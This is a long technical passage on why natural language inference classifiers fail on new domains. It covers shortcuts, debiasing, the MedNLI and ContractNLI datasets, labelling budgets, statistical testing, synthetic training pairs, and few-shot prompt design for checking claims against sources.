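In some pairs, the label depends on a single word. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in the premise, such as "saxophone" with "electric guitar". They used only replacement words that occur in SNLI's training set, so unfamiliar words could not explain a classifier's errors. Three crowd workers checked every pair. People find the resulting 8,193 pairs easier than SNLI's, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1% against 87.7%.

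The classifiers were much less accurate on these pairs. ESIM fell from 87.9% on SNLI to 65.6%, and two other models fell to 62.2% and 51.9%. KIM, the version of ESIM that draws on WordNet, did better, at 83.5%. But 87% of the pairs are contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would have beaten every model in the experiment, including KIM.

ESIM had learned particular word pairs but little about how to relate words in general. Its accuracy was 40.2% on pairs that had never appeared in a contradiction in the training data, with the first word in the premise and the second in the hypothesis. Accuracy was 91.4% for pairs that had appeared this way five to nine times, and 98.5% for those that had appeared a hundred times or more. ESIM did well on colours, which are common in photo captions, but got only 3.3% of the pairs about planets right. It scored 99.7% on synonyms,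 probably without having learned them. The two sentences share all their other words, and a classifier that has not learned how the remaining two are related seems to default to "entailment".

*Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel, 2018) supports this reading with a related experiment that swapped words between premise and hypothesis. For example, if a girl hugs her brother on a footbridge, then two siblings are on a bridge, but the hypothesis no longer follows once "footbridge" and "bridge" are swapped. ESIM was right on 31.5% of swapped pairs of this kind whose correct label had changed, compared with 89.8% of the originals. It often kept the old label, and it also tended to give the label that the two words usually had in training.

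None of these models had BERT's pretraining, from which a network learns a great deal about ordinary words, so their scores are weak evidence about today's classifiers. The gap is more likely to remain in specialist vocabulary. To test for this, someone who works with medical records could list fifty pairs of terms and replace one term with the other in real sentences. "The patient takes warfarin" entails "The patient takes an anticoagulant" but not "The patient takes an antibiotic". Half of the substitutions should keep the sentence true, or the test will repeat the imbalance in Glockner and colleagues' set.

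### Longer premises, and premises of another kind

A photo caption fits on one line, while a patient's file or a court judgment can run to thousands of words, so the classifier may never receive the relevant part. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens for the premise and hypothesis together, and many programs cut off the rest without a warning. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 100 for all their models. If the supporting sentence comes after the cut, "neutral" is a reasonable answer given the text the classifier received, but it is wrong for the full document.

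Even when the whole text fits in the classifier's input, the evidence for a hypothesis may be spread over several sentences. One line of a medical record may name a drug, another may give its dose, and a third may show that the doctor halved it. A classifier trained on SNLI has seen few, if any, examples that require combining facts in this way, because nearly all SNLI premises are single captions.

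The evidence that length itself does harm is weaker than the evidence for the other causes. Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 SNLI pairs, then tested the effect of replacing some of them with machine-written ones. Using pairs with four-sentence premises did not help on the six harder outside datasets, where average accuracy was 58.4%, against 59.6% without them. When the researchers also asked for hypotheses that drew on several parts of the premise, the average rose to 60.9%. SNLI's short premises may therefore matter less than its shortage of examples that require combining information. Subject matter did not seem crucial either, since pairs written in MultiNLI's own genres raised accuracy on MultiNLI no more than pairs written in other genres. However, a small encoder might behave differently, because a large language model has already seen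 many long documents in pretraining.

A simple test for a length problem is to run the classifier twice on each of about thirty statements that the documents support, once with only the supporting sentences as the premise and once with the whole document. If the first run gives entailment and the second gives neutral, the extra text or the cut-off caused the error. If both give neutral, the error has another cause.

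### Different definitions of the labels

Much of Glockner and colleagues' test set depends on SNLI's assumption that both sentences in a pair describe the same event. Under that assumption, a sentence about a man holding a saxophone contradicts one about a man holding an electric guitar. The older entailment contests did not make this assumption, so the pair would be neutral there, since a man could in principle hold both. A classifier trained on data from those contests would therefore be marked wrong on such pairs even if it had learned the meaning of every word correctly.

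When McCoy and colleagues labelled HANS, they could not consistently separate neutral from contradiction in some cases, so they merged the two into "non-entailment". For example, the premise "The judge helped the actor" strictly leaves open whether the actor helped the judge, but it suggests that the actor did not.

Researchers who convert one dataset's labels into another's also have to choose cutoffs. In JOCI, annotators rated how likely each hypothesis was on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Poliak and colleagues converted 1 to contradiction, 5 to entailment and everything in between to neutral. A hypothesis that annotators rated 4 therefore counts as neutral, though it could well count as entailed under the "most likely true" standard.

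Even within one dataset, the gold label may be stricter or looser than the user needs. In one MultiNLI item, the premise gives the share of a hospital company's beds that are empty, and the hypothesis repeats the figure and adds "said the report". The gold label is entailment, although the premise mentions no report. Someone checking attributions might need that addition flagged as an error.

To estimate how much of an apparent failure is disagreement of this kind, two people can label fifty of the classifier's errors using the written definition for the new domain, without seeing the gold labels or the classifier's answers. If they often agree with the classifier, the dataset is a poor match for the task. Scoring the classifier again with neutral and contradiction merged also helps. If the score rises a lot, most of the errors were between those two labels. Such errors hardly matter when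 checking whether a source supports a claim.

### Why training leaves the shortcuts in place

Training lowers the loss on the training pairs through any pattern that predicts the labels, including shortcuts. On hypotheses that contain "sleeping", a classifier that gives each label a probability of 1/3 has an average loss of 1.10. Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of these hypotheses are labeled contradiction. If the remaining hypotheses split evenly between the other two labels, the classifier can reduce its average loss to 0.45 without using the premise, by giving contradiction a probability of 0.88 and the other labels 0.06 each.

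The exceptions could correct a shortcut if there were enough of them. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs in MultiNLI that fit the lexical overlap rule and 261 that break it. MultiNLI has 392,702 training pairs, so a classifier that got all 261 wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of training accuracy. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can handle those pairs with a second shortcut and still keep the first.

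The in-distribution test set does not reveal the problem, because the same workers wrote it under the same instructions. If exceptions are as rare there as in training, a test set of about 10,000 pairs has six or seven of them.

The rule a classifier learns depends partly on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. They changed only the *seed*, a random number that determines the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training pairs. On MultiNLI, all 100 classifiers scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them agreed on 93.1% of the items on average. On the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS, their scores ranged from 5% to 55%. On subject-object swaps, they ranged from 0% to 66%.

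The two kinds of classifier seem to be separate solutions to the same training problem. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on these 100 runs, which found that the classifiers that did relatively well on the overlap pairs lay in different basins of the loss surface from those that failed. A basin is a region of weights with low loss, separated from other basins by weights with higher loss. Further training on the same pairs is therefore unlikely to turn a bad classifier into a good one.

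A ready-made classifier usually comes from a single training run, and its published MultiNLI score is almost no help in predicting whether that run will do well on new text. Someone who trains their own should use several random seeds and compare the resulting models on labelled pairs from the new domain, keeping other pairs aside for the final test.

### Training against a known cue

If the training data contains a cue that people can identify, they can try to keep the classifier from learning it. The best-known method is the *product of experts*. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a bias-only classifier that sees nothing but the cue. For annotation artefacts this would be a hypothesis-only classifier. They then train the main classifier together with it, multiplying the two sets of probabilities:

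p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Here p contains the main classifier's probabilities and b contains the bias-only classifier's. The softmax rescales the products so that they sum to one. The program computes the loss from p̂ but adjusts only the main classifier. After training, the program discards the bias-only classifier and uses p alone.

Suppose that a hypothesis contains "nobody". The bias-only classifier gives contradiction 0.8, neutral 0.1 and entailment 0.1, and the main classifier gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The products are 0.40, 0.03 and 0.02, which add up to 0.45, so p̂ is 0.89, 0.07 and 0.04. How hard a training step pushes up the score of the correct label depends on one minus that label's probability:

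| Correct label | Loss without b | Loss with b | Push without b | Push with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contradiction | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| entailment | 1.61 | 3.11 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The bias-only classifier already predicts the right label when the cue is right, so training does little to teach the main classifier that "nobody" means contradiction. Examples where the cue is wrong produce larger updates to the main classifier than usual, and it can lower the loss on them only by using something else, such as the premise.

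The mathematics behind this assumes that the cue and the rest of the pair are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues violated this assumption by adding two markers to MultiNLI's hypotheses, one that usually matched the label and another that showed when the first was unreliable. In the unreliable cases, the main classifier learned to subtract what the bias-only classifier would add. It gave the label suggested by the first marker an average probability of 22.5%, instead of the 33% an unbiased classifier would have given.

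The method also requires someone to know the cue. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this by using a weak model trained in the ordinary way as the bias-only classifier, because a weak model should pick up the easy cues by itself. A simpler alternative gives less weight to the training pairs that the bias-only classifier finds easy. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) uses this weighting rather than the product of experts named in its title. Accuracy on SNLI barely changed, and the main classifier agreed with a hypothesis-only one on 45.0% of items, down from 49.85%. But the paper gives two different accuracies for the hypothesis-only classifier and reports accuracy only on SNLI, so it offers little guidance for a new domain.

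### How much debiasing has helped

Zhang and colleagues tried five debiasing methods on a small network trained on SNLI. The product of experts did best on their 14 outside datasets, raising average accuracy from 49.4% to 52.7%, while accuracy on SNLI fell from 79.6% to 71.3%. The gain is modest, and the researchers again used labelled items from the target sets for tuning.

For stronger models the gains are smaller still. Stacey and colleagues collected earlier results for models trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without the method. An LSTM is an older kind of network that processes words in order, and RoBERTa is a successor to BERT.

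| Method | Model | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only adversary | LSTM | +1.38 | +1.67 |
| Several adversaries | LSTM | +0.80 | −0.10 |
| Product of experts | BERT | −0.79 | −0.49 |
| Debiased focal loss | BERT | −0.82 | +0.02 |
| Explanation-based regularisation | BERT | +0.38 | +0.85 |
| Supervision from human rationales | BERT | +0.91 | +0.84 |
| NILE (written explanations) | RoBERTa | −2.22 | −2.07 |
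| LIREx (written explanations) | RoBERTa | −0.27 | +0.06 |
| Augmentation aimed at other domains | DeBERTa | +1.21 | +1.40 |

No method gained as much as two points, and four of the nine lost accuracy on the matched genres. The largest gain came from *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019), which attaches a hypothesis-only classifier to the network and reverses its training signal, so the network learns to remove the telltale wording. Changing the underlying model made far more difference than any of these methods. After debiasing, accuracy on the matched genres was 47.2% for the LSTM in the first row and 85.8% for the DeBERTa in the last.

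Testing on MultiNLI may put debiased classifiers at a disadvantage, because its workers followed nearly the same instructions as SNLI's and negative words suggest contradiction in both datasets. A classifier that stops using this cue loses some correct answers on MultiNLI. That could explain why the product of experts helped on Zhang and colleagues' more varied collection but hurt here, although the two experiments also used different models.

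Removing one bias may also fail to help in a new domain for more general reasons. The classifier may rely more on another cue instead, a risk that Stacey and colleagues mention from earlier work. And if the classifier fails because it does not know the drug names, or because the new dataset defines contradiction more narrowly, then correcting its reliance on telltale words does not solve the problem.

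Deleting the biased training pairs also has risks. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word only in neutral and entailed pairs, where it would become a cue for those labels. Deletion also removes easy pairs from which a classifier learns things it needs to know, such as that a dog is an animal.

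## Getting labelled examples in a new domain

Debiasing raises accuracy on new text only slightly, but labelled pairs from the new domain can raise it by more than twenty points, as they did in an experiment with hospital records. These pairs are hard to get in specialist fields because only experts can label them, the experts disagree, and the documents are long or confidential.

### Hospital records

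Crowd workers wrote SNLI, but a hospital cannot send them patients' notes, and few of them could label the notes. Romanov and Shivade therefore had four clinicians build a dataset called MedNLI, described in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018). The premises come from notes in MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified records from 38,597 patients. They are sentences from the "Past Medical History" part of the notes, because the clinicians considered it the most informative. To further reduce the risk to privacy, the team used only the notes of patients who had died (Shivade, 2019, *MedNLI*).

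For each sentence, a clinician wrote a true, a possible and a false statement, as SNLI's workers had done for captions. The instructions gave "Patient has hypertension" as an example of a statement that might be true if "Patient has type II diabetes" is true. The four clinicians wrote 14,049 pairs in six weeks, about a fortieth as many as SNLI contains. Romanov and Shivade then trained three models on MedNLI's 11,232 training pairs and, separately, on SNLI. The table gives the models' percentage accuracy on MedNLI's test set.

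| Model | Trained on MedNLI | Trained on SNLI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 70.2 | 48.4 | 21.8 |
| InferSent | 73.5 | 49.3 | 24.2 |
| ESIM | 73.1 | 50.3 | 22.8 |

Training on MedNLI's small set of medical pairs helped far more than training on SNLI's half a million caption pairs. Training on SNLI before MedNLI raised the bag-of-words model's score by 1.8 points, but lowered InferSent's by 1.8 and ESIM's by 2.5.

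Part of the gain probably comes from learning the clinicians' wording rather than medicine. The wording reveals many labels. A classifier trained on only the MedNLI hypotheses scored 61.9, more than ten points above the SNLI-trained models, which read both texts. A model trained on MedNLI can therefore gain a good deal just by learning how four clinicians phrase a false statement. Real summaries don't contain those phrasings, so the gain on them could be smaller.

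The models are also old. In *HealMed* (2026), the open language model Gemma 3 27B scored 88.67% on English MedNLI pairs without any examples. *Towards Evaluating and Building Versatile Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024) reports 86.63% for GPT-4 and 86.71% for a version of Llama 3 tuned for medicine, so specialised training made little difference there.

MedNLI is free, but users must obtain credentials from PhysioNet, the repository that hosts it, take a course on research with human data and sign an agreement. PhysioNet grants access only for scientific research, which may rule out using the pairs to build a working hospital tool. The agreement also forbids sharing the data with third parties, including by sending it to another company's model through an API. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) explains that this covers datasets derived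 from MIMIC, including MedNLI. PhysioNet strongly recommends running models locally. Researchers who use a cloud service must verify that it does not keep the data, train on it or let anyone review it. Pasting MedNLI pairs into a commercial chatbot as demonstrations would probably break the agreement.

### Contracts

Koreeda and Manning (2021), in *ContractNLI*, avoided the problem of confidentiality by using non-disclosure agreements that companies had already made public. They screened 28,780 candidate documents from American stock-market filings by hand and kept 236. Agreements found through web searches brought the dataset to 607 contracts.

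Annotators checked every contract against the same 17 hypotheses, one of which is that the receiving party may share some confidential information with its employees. They decided whether the contract entails, contradicts or does not mention each hypothesis. If it entails or contradicts the hypothesis, they also marked *evidence spans*, the sentences or list items that justify the label, so that a lawyer can check the label without rereading the contract. Because the hypotheses never change, Koreeda and Manning could write guidelines with examples for each one. Paralegals reviewed the hypotheses, but a computational linguist and two crowd workers did the labelling. Crowd workers earned $18.31 an hour on average.

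The contracts average 2,254 tokens, and 86% of them exceed BERT's limit of 512. Koreeda and Manning split each contract into overlapping windows and gave more weight to windows that seemed to contain evidence. After training on 423 contracts, a large BERT reached 87.5% accuracy, compared with 67.4% for choosing the most common label for each hypothesis and 73.3% for a classifier that only counts words. They did not test a general NLI classifier, so there is no figure comparable to the 22 to 24 points for MedNLI.

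The trained model had hardly learned to use the wording of the hypothesis. When Koreeda and Manning replaced each hypothesis with an arbitrary symbol, accuracy fell only to 84.9%. The model had mostly learned to answer 17 separate questions, so it might do badly on a new one. It also made more errors when clauses contained exceptions. For example, a clause may forbid disclosure to anyone "except its employees", which reverses the answer about employees. On hypotheses where such exceptions occur, accuracy on the rarer label was 77% when the evidence contained no exception and 40% when it contained one in the same span.

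Five years later, a general classifier was still the fallback for law. In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to reason from evidence and used NLI classifiers to score the reasoning. For medicine, they used a classifier trained on MultiNLI and MedNLI. For bar-exam questions, they used a DeBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI because, they write, no legal NLI model is publicly available. They say this in passing, not as the result of a survey, and anyone could train a model on ContractNLI. But a model trained on its 17 questions about non-disclosure agreements would be of little use on a bar exam. Brackin had the same difficulty with privacy policies, since no NLI dataset covers contradictions within one policy.

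### Dividing a small budget

Most people who need to check claims in a new domain will have to label their own pairs, perhaps a few hundred. They can use these pairs to test a checker, demonstrate the task in a prompt, or fine-tune a model. The same pair should not be used for more than one of these purposes, because a checker tested on pairs whose answers it has already seen will look better than it is.

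The first examples to label are those for the test set. Without a test set, nobody can tell whether demonstrations or fine-tuning helped, or whether the ready-made classifier was already good enough. Hasan's study of answers about epidemics had no test set, so its many neutral verdicts are hard to interpret.

A few-shot prompt needs only a handful of labelled pairs as demonstrations. Fine-tuning usually needs many more, although Boglioni and colleagues found that 128 were enough for large language models on an easier task without neutral pairs.

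With 300 labelled pairs, a reasonable division is 200 for the final test, 80 for development and 20 as a pool of demonstrations. The development pairs are for choosing among prompts or setting a threshold. Someone who tries ten prompts on the final test and reports the best score will overstate that prompt's accuracy, since the score is probably high partly by chance.

### Collecting and labelling the pairs

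1. **Sample real claims.** Draw them at random from the summaries or answers that the checker will have to judge, and keep each with its source. Writing hypotheses to order would bring back the artefacts found in SNLI and MedNLI. Take only a few claims from each document, and keep all the claims from one document in the same part of the budget.
2. **Write the label rules.** State how strictly the source must support a claim, and give examples of borderline cases. Try the rules on about thirty pairs and revise them before the real labelling starts.
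3. **Have two people label every pair separately.** Neither should see the other's labels or the checker's verdicts. Ask them to mark the sentences that support or contradict the claim, as in ContractNLI.
4. **Keep the disagreements.** Let the two discuss the pairs on which they differ and agree on a final label if they can, but store both original labels and the reasons for them.

If unsupported claims are rare, a random sample will contain too few of them to estimate what share a checker catches. At a rate of 5%, for example, a sample of 200 will contain about ten. The remedy is to label a second batch in which unsupported claims are more common, such as claims that a simple classifier has flagged, and to report its results separately.

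The rules must also cover claims that the source only implies. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *explicit* entailment, which follows from the words and grammar, from *implied* entailment, which also requires reasoning or background knowledge. In one of its examples, a shopper who forgot to bring a bag has to buy one, which implies that the shop does not give bags away. A large model trained on MultiNLI recognised 96.5% of the explicit entailments in the paper's dataset but only 52.8% of the implied ones. In the metformin record, "The patient tolerated metformin poorly" is an implied entailment. If the rules don't mention such cases, one annotator may label the claim as entailed and the other as neutral.

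The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pairs on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. In a pilot for MedNLI, one clinician labelled the statements another had written, and kappa was 0.78. If each label occurs a third of the time, pₑ is 0.33 and a kappa of 0.78 means agreement on about 85% of pairs. Most disagreements were between "definitely true" and "maybe true". One clinician would think of what is generally true, while the other would think of an exception, such as a patient who was pregnant or lying. For the full dataset, Romanov and Shivade lacked the time and money for more than one label per pair, so nobody knows how many of MedNLI's gold labels a second clinician would reject.

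### When no single label is right

Some disagreements are mistakes, and a third opinion or a discussion can settle them. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes pairs for which only one label is typically correct, but annotators have trouble imagining the situation that would make the hypothesis false. Other disagreements remain no matter how many people are asked. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had annotators rate on a scale how far the premise supports the hypothesis in pairs from five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. Disagreement often persisted when the researchers collected more ratings or changed the amount of context, which suggests that carelessness was not the cause.

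Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, measured how often gold labels change when more people label each pair. They took 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, and collected 100 new labels for each. Workers first had to pass a test on easy pairs, and the researchers later used hidden easy pairs to find and remove those who became careless. The new majority label differed from the original for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs.

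Two of their examples show that a split vote can mean different things. In the first, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original vote was three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. The old label was wrong because five annotators were too few. In the second, a person glides with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person "is falling to safety". The original vote was again three to two for entailment, but the new annotators split 50 to 50, and adding more annotators will not produce a right answer for that pair.

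The changed labels alone make up about 4% of SNLI's development set and 5% of MultiNLI's, and other labels may also be wrong. Published differences between classifiers are often smaller than these percentages. Nie and colleagues also found that the classifiers of the time were almost perfect on pairs with high annotator agreement and barely better than guessing on pairs with low agreement, so many of their apparent errors were on pairs that people also disagree about.

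Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue that models should predict the whole spread of human judgements. Two annotators are too few to show that spread, but their disagreements can identify pairs that may not have a single answer. Accuracy is worth reporting both on all the pairs and on those where the annotators initially agreed. If a checker's errors are mostly on the disputed pairs, the label rules may need more work than the checker does.

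### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose that a checker gets 170 of 200 test pairs right, an accuracy of 85%. A different sample of 200 would have given a somewhat different figure. The 95% interval extends on either side of the measured accuracy *p* by

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.049. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 90%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many pairs:

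| Test pairs | 95% interval around 85% |
|---|---|
| 50 | ± 9.9 points |
| 100 | ± 7.0 points |
| 200 | ± 4.9 points |
| 400 | ± 3.5 points |
| 800 | ± 2.5 points |

The interval is much wider for a single label. If 30 of the 200 claims are unsupported and the checker catches 24 of them, its recall is 80%, plus or minus 14 points.

To compare two checkers, run both on the same pairs. Say that checker A gets 87% right and checker B 82%:

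| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 152 | 22 |
| **A wrong** | 12 | 14 |

The 166 pairs that both got right or both got wrong do not help to separate them. *McNemar's test* uses only the other 34. If the checkers were equally accurate, each would be expected to win about 17 of these. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

(22 − 12)² / (22 + 12) = 100 / 34 = 2.94

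The value of 2.94 is below 3.84, the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level. Its p-value is about 0.09, so two equally accurate checkers would produce a split at least this uneven about 9% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +11 points. A may well be better, but the results from 200 pairs are not enough to show it. If A is five points better and the two disagree this often, the tester needs about 530 pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result.

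A team that cannot label 530 pairs can still use a smaller test to rule out a bad checker. 200 pairs are plenty to tell a checker that scores 85% from one that scores 60%.

### Machine-written training pairs

Hundreds of labelled pairs may be enough for a test, but training a small classifier takes far more, and a language model can write them. Hosseini and colleagues generated 684,929 pairs in three steps:

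1. They showed a Google language model 18 sample texts from eight domains and had it invent new domains. From about 1,000 outputs they chose 38 domains by hand, including recipes, phone conversations, medical text and legal documents.
2. The model wrote premises in each domain, half of them short (21 words on average) and half of them paragraphs (60 words).
3. A second, larger model wrote a hypothesis and its label for each premise. It had learned this from MultiNLI by *prompt-tuning*, which trains a small set of vectors added to the input and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

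Prompting without this training did not produce good pairs. A smaller model fine-tuned for the same job often produced entailed hypotheses by copying part of the premise, and such pairs would teach the word-overlap shortcut.

The researchers then trained T5 models of three sizes on the synthetic pairs and on existing datasets. They tested the models on TRUE, a collection of 11 datasets in which people had judged whether a text is consistent with its source. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve, which is the percentage chance that the model gives a consistent text a higher score than an inconsistent one. Guessing gives 50. ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to fool classifiers, and WANLI contains pairs that a language model wrote with human help.

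| Training data | 60 million weights | 770 million | 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| ANLI | 51.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| WANLI | 65.2 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| All three together | 65.3 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| Synthetic pairs | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

The synthetic pairs helped the smallest model most, raising its score almost seven points above the best alternative. For the largest model, they were no better than pooling the three existing datasets. That model scored higher, at 88.1, when trained on TrueTeacher, a set of machine-written news summaries that a language model had labelled as consistent or inconsistent. TRUE includes several sets of news summaries, so training data that resembled the task worked better than data from 38 domains.

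None of this shows that synthetic pairs work for hospital notes or contracts. The 38 domains include medical and legal text, but TRUE includes neither. The generator learned its labels from MultiNLI, so its labels follow MultiNLI's definition of entailment rather than, say, a rule that a contract must explicitly guarantee the hypothesis. Hosseini and colleagues did not release the pairs, and in most of their experiments a model needed at least 300,000 of them to do well. Someone repeating the method in one domain could take premises from real documents instead of inventing them, and put the domain's label rules in the prompt.

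Synthetic labels are too unreliable for a test set. Three of the researchers labelled 500 of the pairs, and all three agreed on 344. Where at least two agreed, the synthetic label matched their label 80.4% of the time. A checker that made no mistakes would therefore score only about 80% on such a test.

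## Writing the few-shot prompt and reading the answer

Here is a full few-shot prompt for the metformin record, with six invented demonstrations:

```
Decide whether a premise from a patient's record supports a hypothesis
about the same patient.

entailment: a careful reader of the premise would accept the whole hypothesis.
contradiction: the premise rules out at least part of the hypothesis.
neutral: the premise does not support the whole hypothesis, but rules out
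no part of it.

Use only the premise. You may rely on what medical terms mean, such as which
class a drug belongs to. Do not fill gaps with what is usual for patients like
this one. If a treatment stopped, assume it has not restarted.

Premise: Takes atorvastatin 20 mg at night.
Hypothesis: The patient takes a drug that lowers cholesterol.
Label: entailment

Premise: Started lisinopril in May.
Hypothesis: The patient has high blood pressure.
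Label: neutral

Premise: Stopped amoxicillin on day 3 because of a rash.
Hypothesis: The patient is taking amoxicillin.
Label: contradiction

Premise: If Friday's potassium is high, stop spironolactone.
Hypothesis: The patient has stopped spironolactone.
Label: neutral

Premise: Quit smoking in 2010 and has not smoked since.
Hypothesis: The patient no longer smokes.
Label: entailment

Premise: Left knee replaced in 2015. No surgery on the right knee.
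Hypothesis: The patient has had surgery on both knees.
Label: contradiction

Premise: The patient started metformin in March and stopped after two weeks
because of nausea.
Hypothesis: The patient has type 2 diabetes.
Answer with one word: entailment, neutral or contradiction.
Label:
```

The correct answer is neutral, because doctors also prescribe metformin for other conditions. The first three demonstrations answer questions that the metformin record also raises: whether the model may use its knowledge of drug classes, whether a prescription proves a diagnosis, and whether "stopped" rules out "is taking". In the spironolactone pair, the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but drops the "if". The smoking pair is an entailment with negative wording, and the hypothesis about the knees is only half true.

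Most demonstrations should come from the labelled pairs set aside for this purpose, because they resemble the claims the model will judge. Invented pairs can illustrate rules that no real pair does.

### Labels and instructions

Two labels are enough if someone checking a summary only needs to know whether the source supports each claim. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) merged neutral and contradiction in this way and tried two pairs of answers, "entailment"/"other" and "yes"/"no". They did not compare two labels with three, so their results don't show which works better. Three labels are more useful if an editor will delete contradicted claims but look for another source for neutral ones, and the user can still merge neutral and contradiction later. If nobody will act on the difference, two labels are simpler because they need fewer rules.

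The prompt does not tell the model to act as an experienced doctor. *Rethinking STS and NLI in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Nakov, 2023) found that such roles did not improve accuracy on specialist text, and consistently lowered ChatGPT's. ChatGPT also did best without annotation guidelines or demonstrations, while the weaker LLaMA-2 needed demonstrations. The researchers suspect that brief guidelines drew ChatGPT's attention to details and away from the overall meaning.

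Those models are three years old, and the tests covered sentence similarity as well as NLI. A user with a particular standard of entailment still has to state it somewhere. But the result is a good reason to try shorter definitions on the development pairs.

The instruction "Use only the premise" needs the sentence after it, because a model that used no outside knowledge could not connect atorvastatin with cholesterol. The line about what is usual for patients tells the model not to assume that someone on metformin has type 2 diabetes. Even with these instructions, the model may still answer from its own knowledge.

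### How many demonstrations to give

Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five small open models, with 3 to 9 billion weights, on the datasets MultiNLI, SciTail and QNLI. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence, and the label depends on whether the sentence answers the question. Their prompt was much shorter than the one above. It contained the question "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?" and listed the possible answers without defining them.

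For each dataset, they drew ten random sets of 15 demonstrations and removed all 150 pairs from the test items. They then compared nine settings: no demonstrations, a single demonstration (a separate setting for each possible label), one demonstration of every label, and larger numbers up to 15. The table gives macro-F1 without demonstrations and in the best setting, with that setting's number of demonstrations in brackets.

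| Model | MultiNLI | QNLI | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.5 → 45.4 (1) | 62.4 → 73.1 (8) | 32.2 → 56.6 (15) |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 50.8 → 80.6 (15) | 66.6 → 81.9 (10) | 41.2 → 74.5 (5) |
| Mistral 7B | 68.7 → 71.8 (10) | 84.0 → 84.1 (3) | 72.5 → 72.8 (2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 → 68.6 (1) | 77.1 → 82.2 (1) | 78.2 → 86.5 (1) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.9 → 80.9 (15) | 88.7 → 89.6 (15) | 83.8 → 86.2 (10) |

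Demonstrations helped the two smallest models most. Mistral and Gemma 2 gained about three points at most, and Mistral's gains on QNLI and SciTail were not statistically significant. The best number of demonstrations ranged from 1 to 15 with no clear pattern. On QNLI, Llama 3.1 did best with a single entailment demonstration and got worse as more were added.

The scores in the best settings are somewhat too high, because Dikaios and colleagues picked each setting using the same items on which they reported its score. The size of the overstatement depends on how much the score varies between random draws. Suppose that the eight settings with demonstrations were equally good and their errors independent. Judging from the published confidence intervals, picking the highest average would then overstate macro-F1 by about 3.4 points for Llama 3.2 on SciTail, but by only 0.3 for Gemma 2 on MultiNLI.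 The large gains are therefore real, but a user in a new domain does not know the best setting in advance and should expect a lower score than the table shows.

Dikaios and colleagues also conclude that their simple prompt matched or beat more elaborate methods. The evidence for this is weaker, since they took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, some of which used different versions of the models. They also report Mistral's accuracy on MultiNLI as 75.0% in the text but 72.2% in the tables.

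On MultiNLI, Phi-4-mini's macro-F1 was 50.8 without demonstrations, but with one to five demonstrations it gave nearly every pair the same label. With eight, the results still varied widely between draws. With 15, it did as well as Gemma 2, a model more than twice its size. Someone who had tried only three demonstrations would have concluded that Phi-4-mini could not do the task. Counting how often the model gives each label on fifty or so pairs is an easy way to detect this fault, even without gold labels.

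Larger models may respond differently, and nine handwritten demonstrations have improved language models at fact verification. Six demonstrations are a sensible starting point for three labels, because they allow one plain case and one borderline case of each. The user can then test the prompt on the development pairs against a version with no demonstrations. If the two score about the same, the shorter prompt is preferable because it is cheaper to run and has fewer parts that can go wrong.

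### Which labels to show, and in what order

When Dikaios and colleagues gave only one demonstration, an entailment example usually worked best. On MultiNLI, it was statistically significantly better than examples of either other label for Gemma 2 and both Llama models, while Mistral was not sensitive to the label. They suggest that an entailment example gives the model more useful information, but did not test this.

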